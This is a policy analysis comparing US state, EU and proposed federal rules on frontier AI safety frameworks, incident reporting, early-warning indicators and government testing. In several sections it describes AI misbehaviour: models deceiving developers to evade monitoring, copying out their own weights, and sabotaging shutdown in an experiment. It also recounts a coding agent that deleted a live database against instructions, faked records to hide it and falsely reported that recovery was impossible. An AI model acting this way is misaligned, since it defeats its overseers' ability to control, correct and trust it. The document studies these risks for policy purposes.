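| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

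DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country when it took effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports the staggered dates in Illinois and argues that the three states have together created a de facto national standard, since developers offer the same models everywhere. That seems right for the largest companies, which would gain little from writing one safety plan for California and a weaker one for New York.

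### The safety framework

In all three states, a developer's main duty is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, a written plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. The plan must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, its response to critical safety incidents, and the risks of using a model inside the company.

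"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow meaning in these laws. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
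- evade the control of its developer or user

Damage doesn't include a fall in a company's share price, or harm from information that anyone could already find elsewhere in much the same form.

Weight theft falls under another of the ten topics, the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against outsiders and insiders. It is not on this list because theft is something a person does to a model. California and Illinois require a developer to describe how it "approaches" these practices, and New York requires it to describe how it "handles" them. None of the three states specifies which attackers the defenses must stop. A developer would seem to satisfy this requirement by publishing and following a framework in which it commits to protect weights only against lone amateurs (SL1 on RAND's scale).

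### Risk assessments and state filings

A large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed one. The summary includes the results and how much outside evaluators took part. Illinois also requires the summary to be machine-readable. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the full version for five years.

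These public summaries cover only models that the developer makes available to others. For models that it uses internally, the developer sends a confidential summary of any risk assessment to a state agency every three months. In California, the agency is the Office of Emergency Services, which normally handles wildfires and earthquakes. California lets the developer switch to another "reasonable schedule" by notifying the office, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to any change.

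These internal summaries may be the most useful warning in any of the state laws, because developers often use a new model internally before anyone outside the company sees it. But the summaries cover only the assessments a developer chose to make, so one that runs few tests will have little to send.

New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The penalty for a missing statement is $1,000 a day. This requirement resembles a license, except that the agency has no stated power to reject a statement because a model is unsafe. The statement lists the company's owners and three contacts for official inquiries. In the case of the unknown model on rented machines, a state official would at least have someone to call.

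New York's financial regulator will run the state's program and can write rules. It may add reporting and publication requirements, such as having developers send it their frameworks. The act doesn't clearly let it set a minimum level of security.

### Audits, whistleblowers and penalties

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from transparency to verification. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, though the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer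 must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and determines whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on frameworks. An audit could expose a developer that promised to test a model and then skipped the test. It is much less likely to expose one whose framework was weak from the start, because the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the promised measures are good enough. The state can also request the report, but only with the developer's redactions.

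California considered requiring audits earlier. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a bill, apparently an earlier version of SB 53, that would have delayed a similar requirement until 2030 to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow. The final law does not require audits. Illinois gives auditors two years less than that bill would have, and they will have to develop much of their method as they go.

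Whistleblowers are another check on what developers write about themselves. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors every quarter. In court, if the employee shows that reporting contributed to the punishment, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway.

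This partly solves the problem in Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control scenario, in which worried employees don't know whom to contact. Its weakness is that "covered employees" include only people responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. A network engineer who notices model weights leaving the company's network might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report lawbreaking. The pre-enactment text of the Illinois bill has similar protections but doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company.

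The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, and for a company with $20 billion in revenue it is 0.005%. Only the attorney general can sue for it. A developer would probably worry more about a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the fine.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and test their models, including by simulating attacks on them. They must also ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. This requires more than describing their security, but the Act doesn't specify what level is adequate.

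The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details how developers can comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A signatory begins by writing a security goal that lists the attackers it intends to stop. The goal must cover outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects. It must also take account of what the model can do now and what the company expects it to do later. The code then lists measures for reaching the goal:

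- **Copies of the weights.** The developer keeps a secure register of every device and location that stores them, with alerts if somebody copies them to a device it doesn't manage.
- **Encryption.** Weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and the developer decrypts them only into temporary memory for legitimate use.
- **Access.** Only the people and software that need access get it, with multi-factor login and a review at least every six months. Limits on output make it slower to extract weights through an interface.
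- **Buildings.** Only necessary staff may enter data centers and other sensitive areas, and the developer inspects them for unauthorized people and devices.
- **Insiders.** People who could reach the weights undergo background checks.
- **The model itself.** Sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments, reduce the chance that a model copies itself out. The developer also checks training data for tampering.
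- **Testing.** Outside experts review the defenses, specialists simulate attacks on the network, and a security team monitors for intrusions.

A developer may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it.

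The list is much more specific than anything in the state laws. It also covers a model that copies itself out of the developer's systems, which the NSA's duty in section 6601 doesn't mention. But it lets developers decide whether to include foreign intelligence services among the attackers they expect. A draft from March 2025 required at least RAND's SL3, the level for cybercrime groups and insiders, but the final version dropped that reference. A developer that applied the whole list well would probably stop most criminals but might not stop an SL4 operation by a leading state agency.

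The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2, 2026. For the company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU requires disclosure mainly to the regulator, whereas California requires publication. A regulator can read details that would help a thief if they were public, but outsiders have to trust that the AI Office is reading them carefully.

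### The Great American AI Act draft

No federal law imposes comparable duties on frontier developers. The most detailed proposal is the US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It keeps the 10^26 threshold and the $500 million test for large developers, but would not count a company with $50 million or less in revenue as a frontier developer.

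The draft would give large developers a year to publish a safety framework much like the one in the state laws. They could be fined up to $1 million for each day of a violation, or up to $365 million for one that lasted a year. Smaller frontier developers would face fines too. The draft would also establish in law the Commerce Department's testing center, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and authorize $100 million a year for it.

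The draft's audits go much further than those in Illinois. The center would license "independent verification organizations", and each large developer would have to hire one to audit it every six months. The auditor would judge whether the developer had followed its framework and whether the framework and safeguards were adequate. If the auditor later changed its conclusion, for example because a model had gained a new ability, it would have seven days to tell the center. The center could also order an extra audit after an incident.

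Oddly, a developer's risk reduction counts as "adequate" if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of each. In an invented example, a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing $100 billion in damage has an expected loss of $10 billion, so it would pass if its anticipated benefits were worth $20 billion. This test would allow the most risk from the most commercially valuable models, which are likely to be the most capable as well.

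An unfavorable audit would also have limited effect. The draft lists fines for failing to hire an auditor, denying it access, failing to keep records, and failing to file a truthful report afterwards, but none for having inadequate safeguards. The developer must explain which of the recommended fixes it has made, "if any". The center's director could close this gap by specifying when corrective action is mandatory, and the Commerce Department could do so by setting thresholds and methods for managing catastrophic risk. Commerce's power and the developers' duties would both expire after three years.

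The whistleblower section covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and offers reinstatement and double back pay. It protects reports about violations of federal law, so an employee who reported a grave danger that broke no federal law would have stronger protection under SB 53.

### Override of state laws

The draft would bar states from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It exempts laws of general application and laws on what happens after a developer releases a model. States might therefore still be able to enforce SB 53's duty to publish a report with each release, but probably not its rules on securing unreleased weights and on internal use.

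The override would begin when the president signed the bill, but developers would have up to a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that year, a company could be subject to neither the state nor the federal duty. Most large developers would probably keep their existing frameworks in place, but nobody could fine them for breaking one. Starting the override on the day the federal duties begin would fix this problem with little downside.

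The federal duties and the override would both lapse after three years unless Congress renewed them. Until then, state attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports and sue developers under the federal law.

Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, on July 23, 2026. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* is meant to provide federal oversight of frontier AI development and deployment. It turns one part of the June draft into a bill and would require audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* explains that the requirements would vary with a developer's size and that the bill would set uniform national standards for incident reports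 and catastrophic risk assessments. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), which tracked the bill into September, lists no action after it was referred to two committees on the day it was introduced.

Representative Scott Peters, a cosponsor, contrasts the bill's uniform standards with "a fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Congress can guarantee uniformity only by overriding at least some state law. The argument for this is that a developer shouldn't have to track dozens of different rules for a product it sells nationwide. That argument is weaker for frontier safety than for most AI legislation, because the three states with frontier safety laws copied most of the same text. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act in July, he blamed Congress and the president for failing to pass similar legislation, the Daily Herald reported.

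In Illinois, a developer can satisfy the state by following a designated federal standard, but only if that standard requires equivalent incident reporting and outside audits. This would spare companies duplicate paperwork, and the state's own requirements would still apply if the federal standard were weaker on either point.

### Developers as authors of their own standards

Critics of the state laws mainly object that developers write the plans the state then judges them by. Defenders usually reply that flexible duties keep up with the technology and that the state can enforce published promises.

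A state can enforce a specific promise more easily than a vague one. Suppose one company promises "industry-leading protection" for its weights, while a competitor promises that two security officers will approve every new copy. A single unapproved copy would prove that the competitor broke its promise, but the first company could have its weights stolen and still argue that it had kept its word. The threat of a fine therefore gives lawyers a reason to remove the details that would make a framework useful. New York's requirement to describe practices "in detail" and the bans on misleading statements discourage this, but neither forces a company to promise much.

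A developer can also change its promise without anyone's approval, though it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could drop the rule about two security officers and copy the weights freely the next day, and the public might not learn of the change for a month.

Still, mandatory publication is an improvement on the voluntary frameworks that the largest developers already had when California passed SB 53. The legislature found that developers' reporting was inconsistent, and a company could ignore its framework or quietly drop it. Now it must cover the ten topics, follow what it wrote and publicly explain any weakening of its commitments. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. That is a sensible start if the later regulation follows.

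Flexibility is a strong argument against writing specific methods into law. A statute that named a particular encryption product or chip would soon be out of date, and fixed numbers also become outdated, as the 10^26 threshold shows. The argument is weaker against requiring results. A law could require defenses that would probably stop a cybercrime group, or a state agency for the most dangerous models, and let the developer choose those defenses. RAND's levels work this way, and the EU nearly adopted one of them as a minimum. But someone in government would have to judge whether the defenses were good enough. The Commerce Department's testing center is the obvious candidate in the United States, but it would need far more staff and a permanent leader first.

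## Reporting incidents and spotting warning signs

Frontier developers may write their own safety plans, but they must report some failures to a government. Laws differ widely in how they define a reportable incident, which is an event that a developer or operator must report to an authority within a set time. For example, the theft of a model's weights can require a report in Brussels within five days but none in California.

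### The path of a report

An incident report is useful only if somebody notices an event, decides that it meets a legal definition and sends the report to an authority. Officials must then check the report and pass it to people who can act.

A developer can fail to notice an incident without breaking the law. Reporting deadlines start when a developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred, so a developer with poor monitoring has fewer reports to file. The three state laws do not penalize a developer for noticing an incident late unless it also broke a promise in its own safety framework.

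The second step usually falls to a company's lawyers, and small differences in wording affect how much time they have. California's deadline runs from "discovering the critical safety incident". New York's runs from when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, according to the text from the New York State Senate, and Illinois uses the same phrase. If an engineer finds strong evidence today and an investigation confirms it in three weeks, the report would be due within three days in New York and Illinois, while a developer in California could argue that it had 36 days.

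Reports can also go to the wrong place. When an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to notify "an authority" within 24 hours, and the developer decides which one is appropriate. It can sensibly call the police or a public health agency first, but the person who answers may not know what model weights are. The engineer who finds an unknown model on rented machines has no duty to report under these laws, because renting out chips doesn't by itself make a cloud company a frontier developer, but the engineer could still use the reporting channel that each state must open to the public.

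Checking reports and passing them on are the weakest steps. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports, but SB 53 sets no deadline and gives the office no power to demand a developer's logs. The office may forward a report to the federal government but doesn't have to, even though a state emergency office can do very little about a foreign intelligence service.

### What counts as an incident

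The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) uses the term "critical safety incident" for four events:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk, in the narrow sense that the act gives the term, materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
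- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The Illinois General Assembly's act lists the same four. New York's amended act copies most of California's definitions, apparently including this one. The version Governor Hochul first signed would have covered the theft of model weights even if no one was injured, provided the theft gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

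Requiring an injury is a serious flaw in a rule about theft. A thief needs time to set up and use a stolen model, and during that time a government could still warn likely targets or look for the machines. Once someone is hurt, the report is mostly useful to investigators. The injury requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which applies only to events that already meet the definition. In practice, a 24-hour report can come before the first injury only when a model has deceived its developer or the first harm was to property. Oddly, the whistleblower section of SB 53 has its own definition, which also includes weight theft that causes damage to or loss of property, but the reporting section omits those words.

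The three states' laws mostly don't require companies to report near misses, except for deception, which counts even if it causes no actual harm. Incidents inside the company can be reportable too, and the report must state whether internal use was involved. The laws exclude deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". A company therefore doesn't have to report that a model disabled its monitoring in a test of whether it would, but might have to if this happened during an ordinary coding test. This distinction will be hard to apply to cases like the July 2026 break-in, which began in a test of hacking skills.

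The EU's Code of Practice gives developers more to report. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if no one is hurt, including the theft of weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out. Unlike the state laws, it has no exemption for tests, but it sets no deadline for reporting near misses. The AI Act's own definition of a serious incident lists death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights, but doesn't mention stolen weights. A developer that hasn't signed the code could therefore argue that it has no duty to report a theft.

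| | Deadline for the first report | Does copying the weights count by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days from discovery | No |
| New York | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Apparently not |
| Illinois | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No |
| EU code | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Yes |

Under the code, a developer also sends an update every four weeks until the incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days after that. The state laws allow amended reports but don't require them. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. For a theft, the definition of a reportable incident matters more than the deadline.

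### Cybersecurity reporting

General cybersecurity laws could fill part of this gap because they apply to what happened to a computer system, regardless of what a model later does. CIRCIA would require critical infrastructure companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred. CISA's 2024 proposal for the rule counts a substantial loss of confidentiality, so the theft of a company's most valuable file would very likely qualify, but a failed attack would not. CISA must share a report with other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours, which makes CIRCIA much stronger than the state laws on sharing reports. But the rule was still not final in November, and whether it covers a particular AI developer will depend on its wording.

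The EU's NIS2 directive, which each member state puts into its own law, has applied since October 2024. It covers operators in sectors such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, including cloud and data center companies. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. For cloud and data center companies, a 2024 Commission rule treats an incident as significant if it has exposed or could expose the company's own trade secrets. An AI developer that runs its own cloud service could be covered. If the developer only rents machines, the model weights are its trade secret, not the cloud company's, so the duty to report is less clear. Reporting near misses under NIS2 is voluntary.

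### A theft discovered on Thursday

Suppose a thief copies a model's weights on Monday, February 1, 2027. The developer's security team finds clear evidence at 10 a.m. on Thursday, February 4. The developer is large, operates in all three states, has signed the EU code and sells a model to the US Defense Department. None of the reporting deadlines is counted from Monday, so the three-day delay in finding the evidence doesn't change them.

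| Regime | Report due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| California | No report for the theft alone; Friday, February 19, if it has injured someone | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York | Apparently none for the theft alone; Sunday, February 7, if it has injured someone | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | No report for the theft alone; Sunday, February 7, if it has injured someone | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
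| EU code | Tuesday, February 9 | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| NIS2, if it covers the developer | Friday, February 5; fuller notification by Sunday, February 7; final report by March 7 | National cyber response team or regulator |
| CIRCIA, if its rule is in force and covers the developer | Sunday, February 7 | CISA |
| S. 4656, if enacted and in the contract | Sunday, February 7 | Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering |
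| Section 1501, if enacted and applicable | "Prompt", with no date | Official chosen by the Secretary of Defense |

The state dates apply if the developer also learns of the injury on Thursday morning. None of the American regimes in the table currently requires a report of the theft itself. A sensible developer would call the FBI that morning anyway, but because the call would be voluntary, a developer might instead spend several days deciding how much to admit before calling.

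### Reports to the Defense Department

The last two rows of the table are proposals from 2026. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 4656 on June 2, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) would put a reporting clause in the department's contracts with companies that supply frontier models, and would add it to existing contracts within 90 days of enactment.

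The bill's list of incidents is the broadest of any text compared here. Contractors would have 72 hours to report theft of weights, a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, infiltration by a foreign adversary, a compromised supply chain, or poisoned data. The same deadline would apply to credible evidence of an attempted theft and to a serious weakness that could allow one. Contractors would have seven days to report other serious vulnerabilities and "materially concerning model behavior", such as deception or a large increase in hacking ability that the department didn't know about. The department would then have a week to notify Congress.

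The clause would apply to any model the contractor develops, including models the department never uses, which the security rules in last year's defense act don't cover. A developer with no defense contract would still have no duty to report. The bill also sets no fine for a missed report, so enforcement would depend on how willing the department was to threaten a supplier it may badly need.

Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (May 2026 version) would create a program for reporting AI incidents within the Defense Department. It would cover cases where an AI system causes unintended harm, breaks its approved limits, seriously degrades a mission, or, in a near miss, could foreseeably have caused significant harm. The theft of a developer's model weights fits these categories poorly, because they all describe things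 a system does. Exploitable weaknesses would also be reportable, so the department might learn of the vulnerability the thief used if it also affected a military system.

The program would sort reports by whether they need a local, program-level or department-wide response. For a department-wide problem, officials would have to write a corrective plan and confirm the fixes were in place before anyone continued using the system. This is the only text here that directly connects a report to a decision about whether a system may keep running.

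### Signs that precede an incident

A government that waits for a reportable incident may have little time left to act. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a report for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), borrows a method that intelligence agencies developed in the Cold War to anticipate attacks. Analysts first list indicators, which are things an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving troops. Evidence that one of these is happening is called an indication, and a set of indications can trigger a response that officials have already planned.

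IST proposes seven indicators of loss of control, based partly on four closed-door discussions with AI companies, researchers and policy experts. The report is for both companies and officials, but who could watch for each sign depends largely on who has access to the data.

| Indicator | What an observer might notice | Who probably has the data |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (hiding misaligned goals) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning records, invented explanations | Developer |
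| Manipulation | Behavior that adapts to how easily a user can be swayed | Developer, companies deploying the model |
| Deception | Different answers in tests and in real use | Developer, outside testers |
| Self-preservation | Concealed errors, resistance to shutdown or retraining | Developer, companies running agents |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Unusual network connections or permission requests, attempts to copy data out | Developer, cloud company |
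| Goal misgeneralization (learning the wrong goal) | Success in training, then harmful or useless behavior in new settings | Developer, users |
| Drift | Unlogged changes to the model, gradual loss of truthfulness | Developer |

Governments would see very few warning signs directly. Periodic tests by an outside body would help, but IST warns that they won't be enough for newer systems, because models can behave differently when they detect a test. It wants continuous monitoring after release, which in practice the companies would do themselves. Officials would receive few of the results under the state laws, since most warning signs fall well short of a critical safety incident.

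Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also propose a scale from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, where control has fundamentally failed. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research, such as OpenAI's o3 model sabotaging a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs in an experiment by Palisade Research. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 includes consistent patterns across several deployments, or two indicators in the same system.

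The scale needs clearer rules. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a company's live database against explicit instructions, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage, and falsely claimed that recovery was impossible. IST treats this as an isolated incident, which suggests Level 2. But it also finds three indicators in the case, along with concealment and real damage, all of which appear in the Level 4 description. That description also includes widespread incidents, and it's unclear whether a case has to meet every condition or only some. Two officials on an emergency call could therefore rate the same event "medium" and "severe".

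### False alarms

When dangerous events are rare, even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a developer checks a million agent sessions a day and ten of them are dangerous. Its monitor catches 90 percent of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. Each day it will raise about nine real alarms and 1,000 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and no government office could usefully receive them all.

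Requiring two separate signs greatly reduces false alarms. If a second monitor is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's, both will flag about eight dangerous sessions and only one harmless one. In practice, the improvement will be smaller because an unusual but harmless task can trigger both monitors. It still supports IST's decision to treat two indicators in one system as more serious than one.

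IST's levels have no step for confirming an alarm or for lowering the level once an alarm proves false, and officials would need both. If lowering the level means admitting a mistake in public, they will hesitate to raise it. Section 1501 addresses a related problem by protecting service members, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith, even if they are wrong. A developer could use the same rule internally. An engineer would check the logs within an hour or two, and the company would call the government only about alarms that survive the check. IST points out that AI systems can act faster than people can respond, so at the higher levels the company may have to pause the agent before checking.

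### What early reporting costs

A report filed in the first day or two will often be wrong. The developer may not know whether the thief got the whole file, or whether there was a human thief at all. Officials who act on a bad first guess could accuse the wrong country or shut down the wrong machines. This risk is a strong reason to label early reports as provisional and a weak reason to wait 15 days, because the authorities can correct a mistaken report but can't recover the lost time.

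Legal exposure is probably the bigger deterrent to reporting. In Illinois, the Attorney General receives the report and is also the only official who can sue the developer under the act. If the theft happened because the company ignored its own safety framework, reporting it comes close to admitting a violation. In California, the maximum fine for hiding an incident is the same as for the broken promise it might expose, so a company that expects to keep the incident secret has little financial reason to report it. CIRCIA handles this better because regulators can't base enforcement on information they got solely from a CIRCIA report, and courts can't admit the report as evidence. The company remains liable for what it did, but reporting doesn't make its legal position worse.

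Collecting incident reports also creates a target, since a file of unrepaired weaknesses at every leading developer would be extremely valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The three states keep the reports out of public records, and California also limits access to reports about internal use to staff who need them, but these rules don't stop hackers. More detailed reports would be more useful to both defenders and thieves. California's form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use was involved, which would not help either group much. Reports under S. 4656 would cover how the attackers got in and what they took, and the department would send this information to at least six offices, including the NSA's AI center and Cyber Command. Those offices could act on the information, but it could also leak from any of them.

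NIS2's two-stage reporting is a good compromise. The first alert only has to include what happened, whether the attack seems malicious and whom to call, which is enough for officials to start preparing. The technical details can be sent two days later, over a secure channel, to the few people who will use them.

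## Government powers to test a model and to order it stopped

Once officials know about a dangerous model, they have to find out what it can do and, if necessary, have it switched off. Congress has passed no law designed for either task. Developers choose whether to give federal agencies early access to new models. When the government forced two frontier models offline in June 2026, it relied on export law.

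### Early access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework for sharing models and a classified process for measuring a model's advanced cyber abilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

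Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give agencies access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. A partner such as a bank or power company could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before attackers get a similar model.

Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would still comply with the order. A draft that Trump abandoned in May had set the window at 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order also doesn't require developers to wait for test results or fix what the agencies find. Under its terms, nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or government clearance before release.

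Finding a weakness helps defenders only if somebody repairs it. The order therefore gave the Treasury Department 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, and decide which repairs are most urgent. It may be the order's most useful contribution to readiness, but its funding is uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

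*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the NSA's lead role a significant institutional choice. The agency knows how skilled attackers work, so it is well qualified to judge a model's hacking ability. But it also breaks into foreign networks, and three days after the order the president signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a model's abilities may be a poor judge of whether the model is too dangerous to release.

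The benchmark also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

### What the August deadline produced

The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline, but it would not disclose the contents, who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* also relied on an official's statement. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

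On August 4, more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, sent representatives to the White House to review the framework. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), reports that participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details, so the framework may have been less finished than the announcement suggested. Attending the meeting didn't commit a company to anything, and the government has published no list of developers that share their models under the framework.

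The administration's advisers told the companies that the tests would not, for now, include open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The framework therefore leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most. If a later test goes badly, a developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it can't withdraw weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

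The White House also hadn't put any one official in charge. 高 lists the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary as joint leaders of the work. A developer that found something alarming during a joint test would have no clear way of knowing which of the three offices could make a decision.

The accord that executives signed at the White House on September 29 did not fill these gaps. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI joined it. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it commits the companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Those checks could be valuable, but they don't give the government any power to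 test models.

### Bills for mandatory testing

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on September 18, 2026. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful models to give the NSA full access before release. The NSA would evaluate whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The bill covers a much better range of dangers than the executive order does, but the NSA would need biologists and chemists, or help from agencies that employ them.

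The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would have the Energy Department test AI models. Every developer that uses more than a set amount of computing would have to submit its models before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons, so it already has scientists who can work with secret weapons information. A computing threshold lets a developer tell in advance whether the law applies, which it can't do with a classified benchmark.

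Neither bill has become law. In September the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Republican senators blocked attempts that month to pass two AI safety bills by a fast-track procedure, according to Lau and colleagues. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the deadlock to Trump's opposition to regulation.

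Both bills, like the executive order, tie testing to a model's release. This timing makes sense for misuse, because customers can't misuse a model before they have access to it, but it is too late for some losses of control. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and a developer may use an unreleased model internally for months. Tests for loss of control would have to start before developers give a model broad access to their systems.

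### Voluntary and mandatory access

Voluntary access has advantages. A developer that expects help from the government may show it more than a law could easily make it disclose, such as half-trained models and the results of its own failed tests. Agencies can also change a voluntary program quickly. The executive order led to a framework of some kind in two months, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has been pending for more than a year.

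The main weakness of a voluntary testing program is incomplete coverage. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Companies that are careless about safety also seem the least likely to volunteer, so a program that works well with most developers could still miss the most dangerous model.

The program may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. In late June, the government asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW, and 高 reports that officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues there that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Ropes & Gray similarly expects that the review window and the list of trusted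 partners could become requirements in practice.

The drawbacks of informal pressure are a strong argument for writing the duty into law. Informal pressure puts much of the burden of a legal duty on companies without giving them fixed rules or a right to appeal. It also gives the public no assurance that officials will apply the same pressure to every developer.

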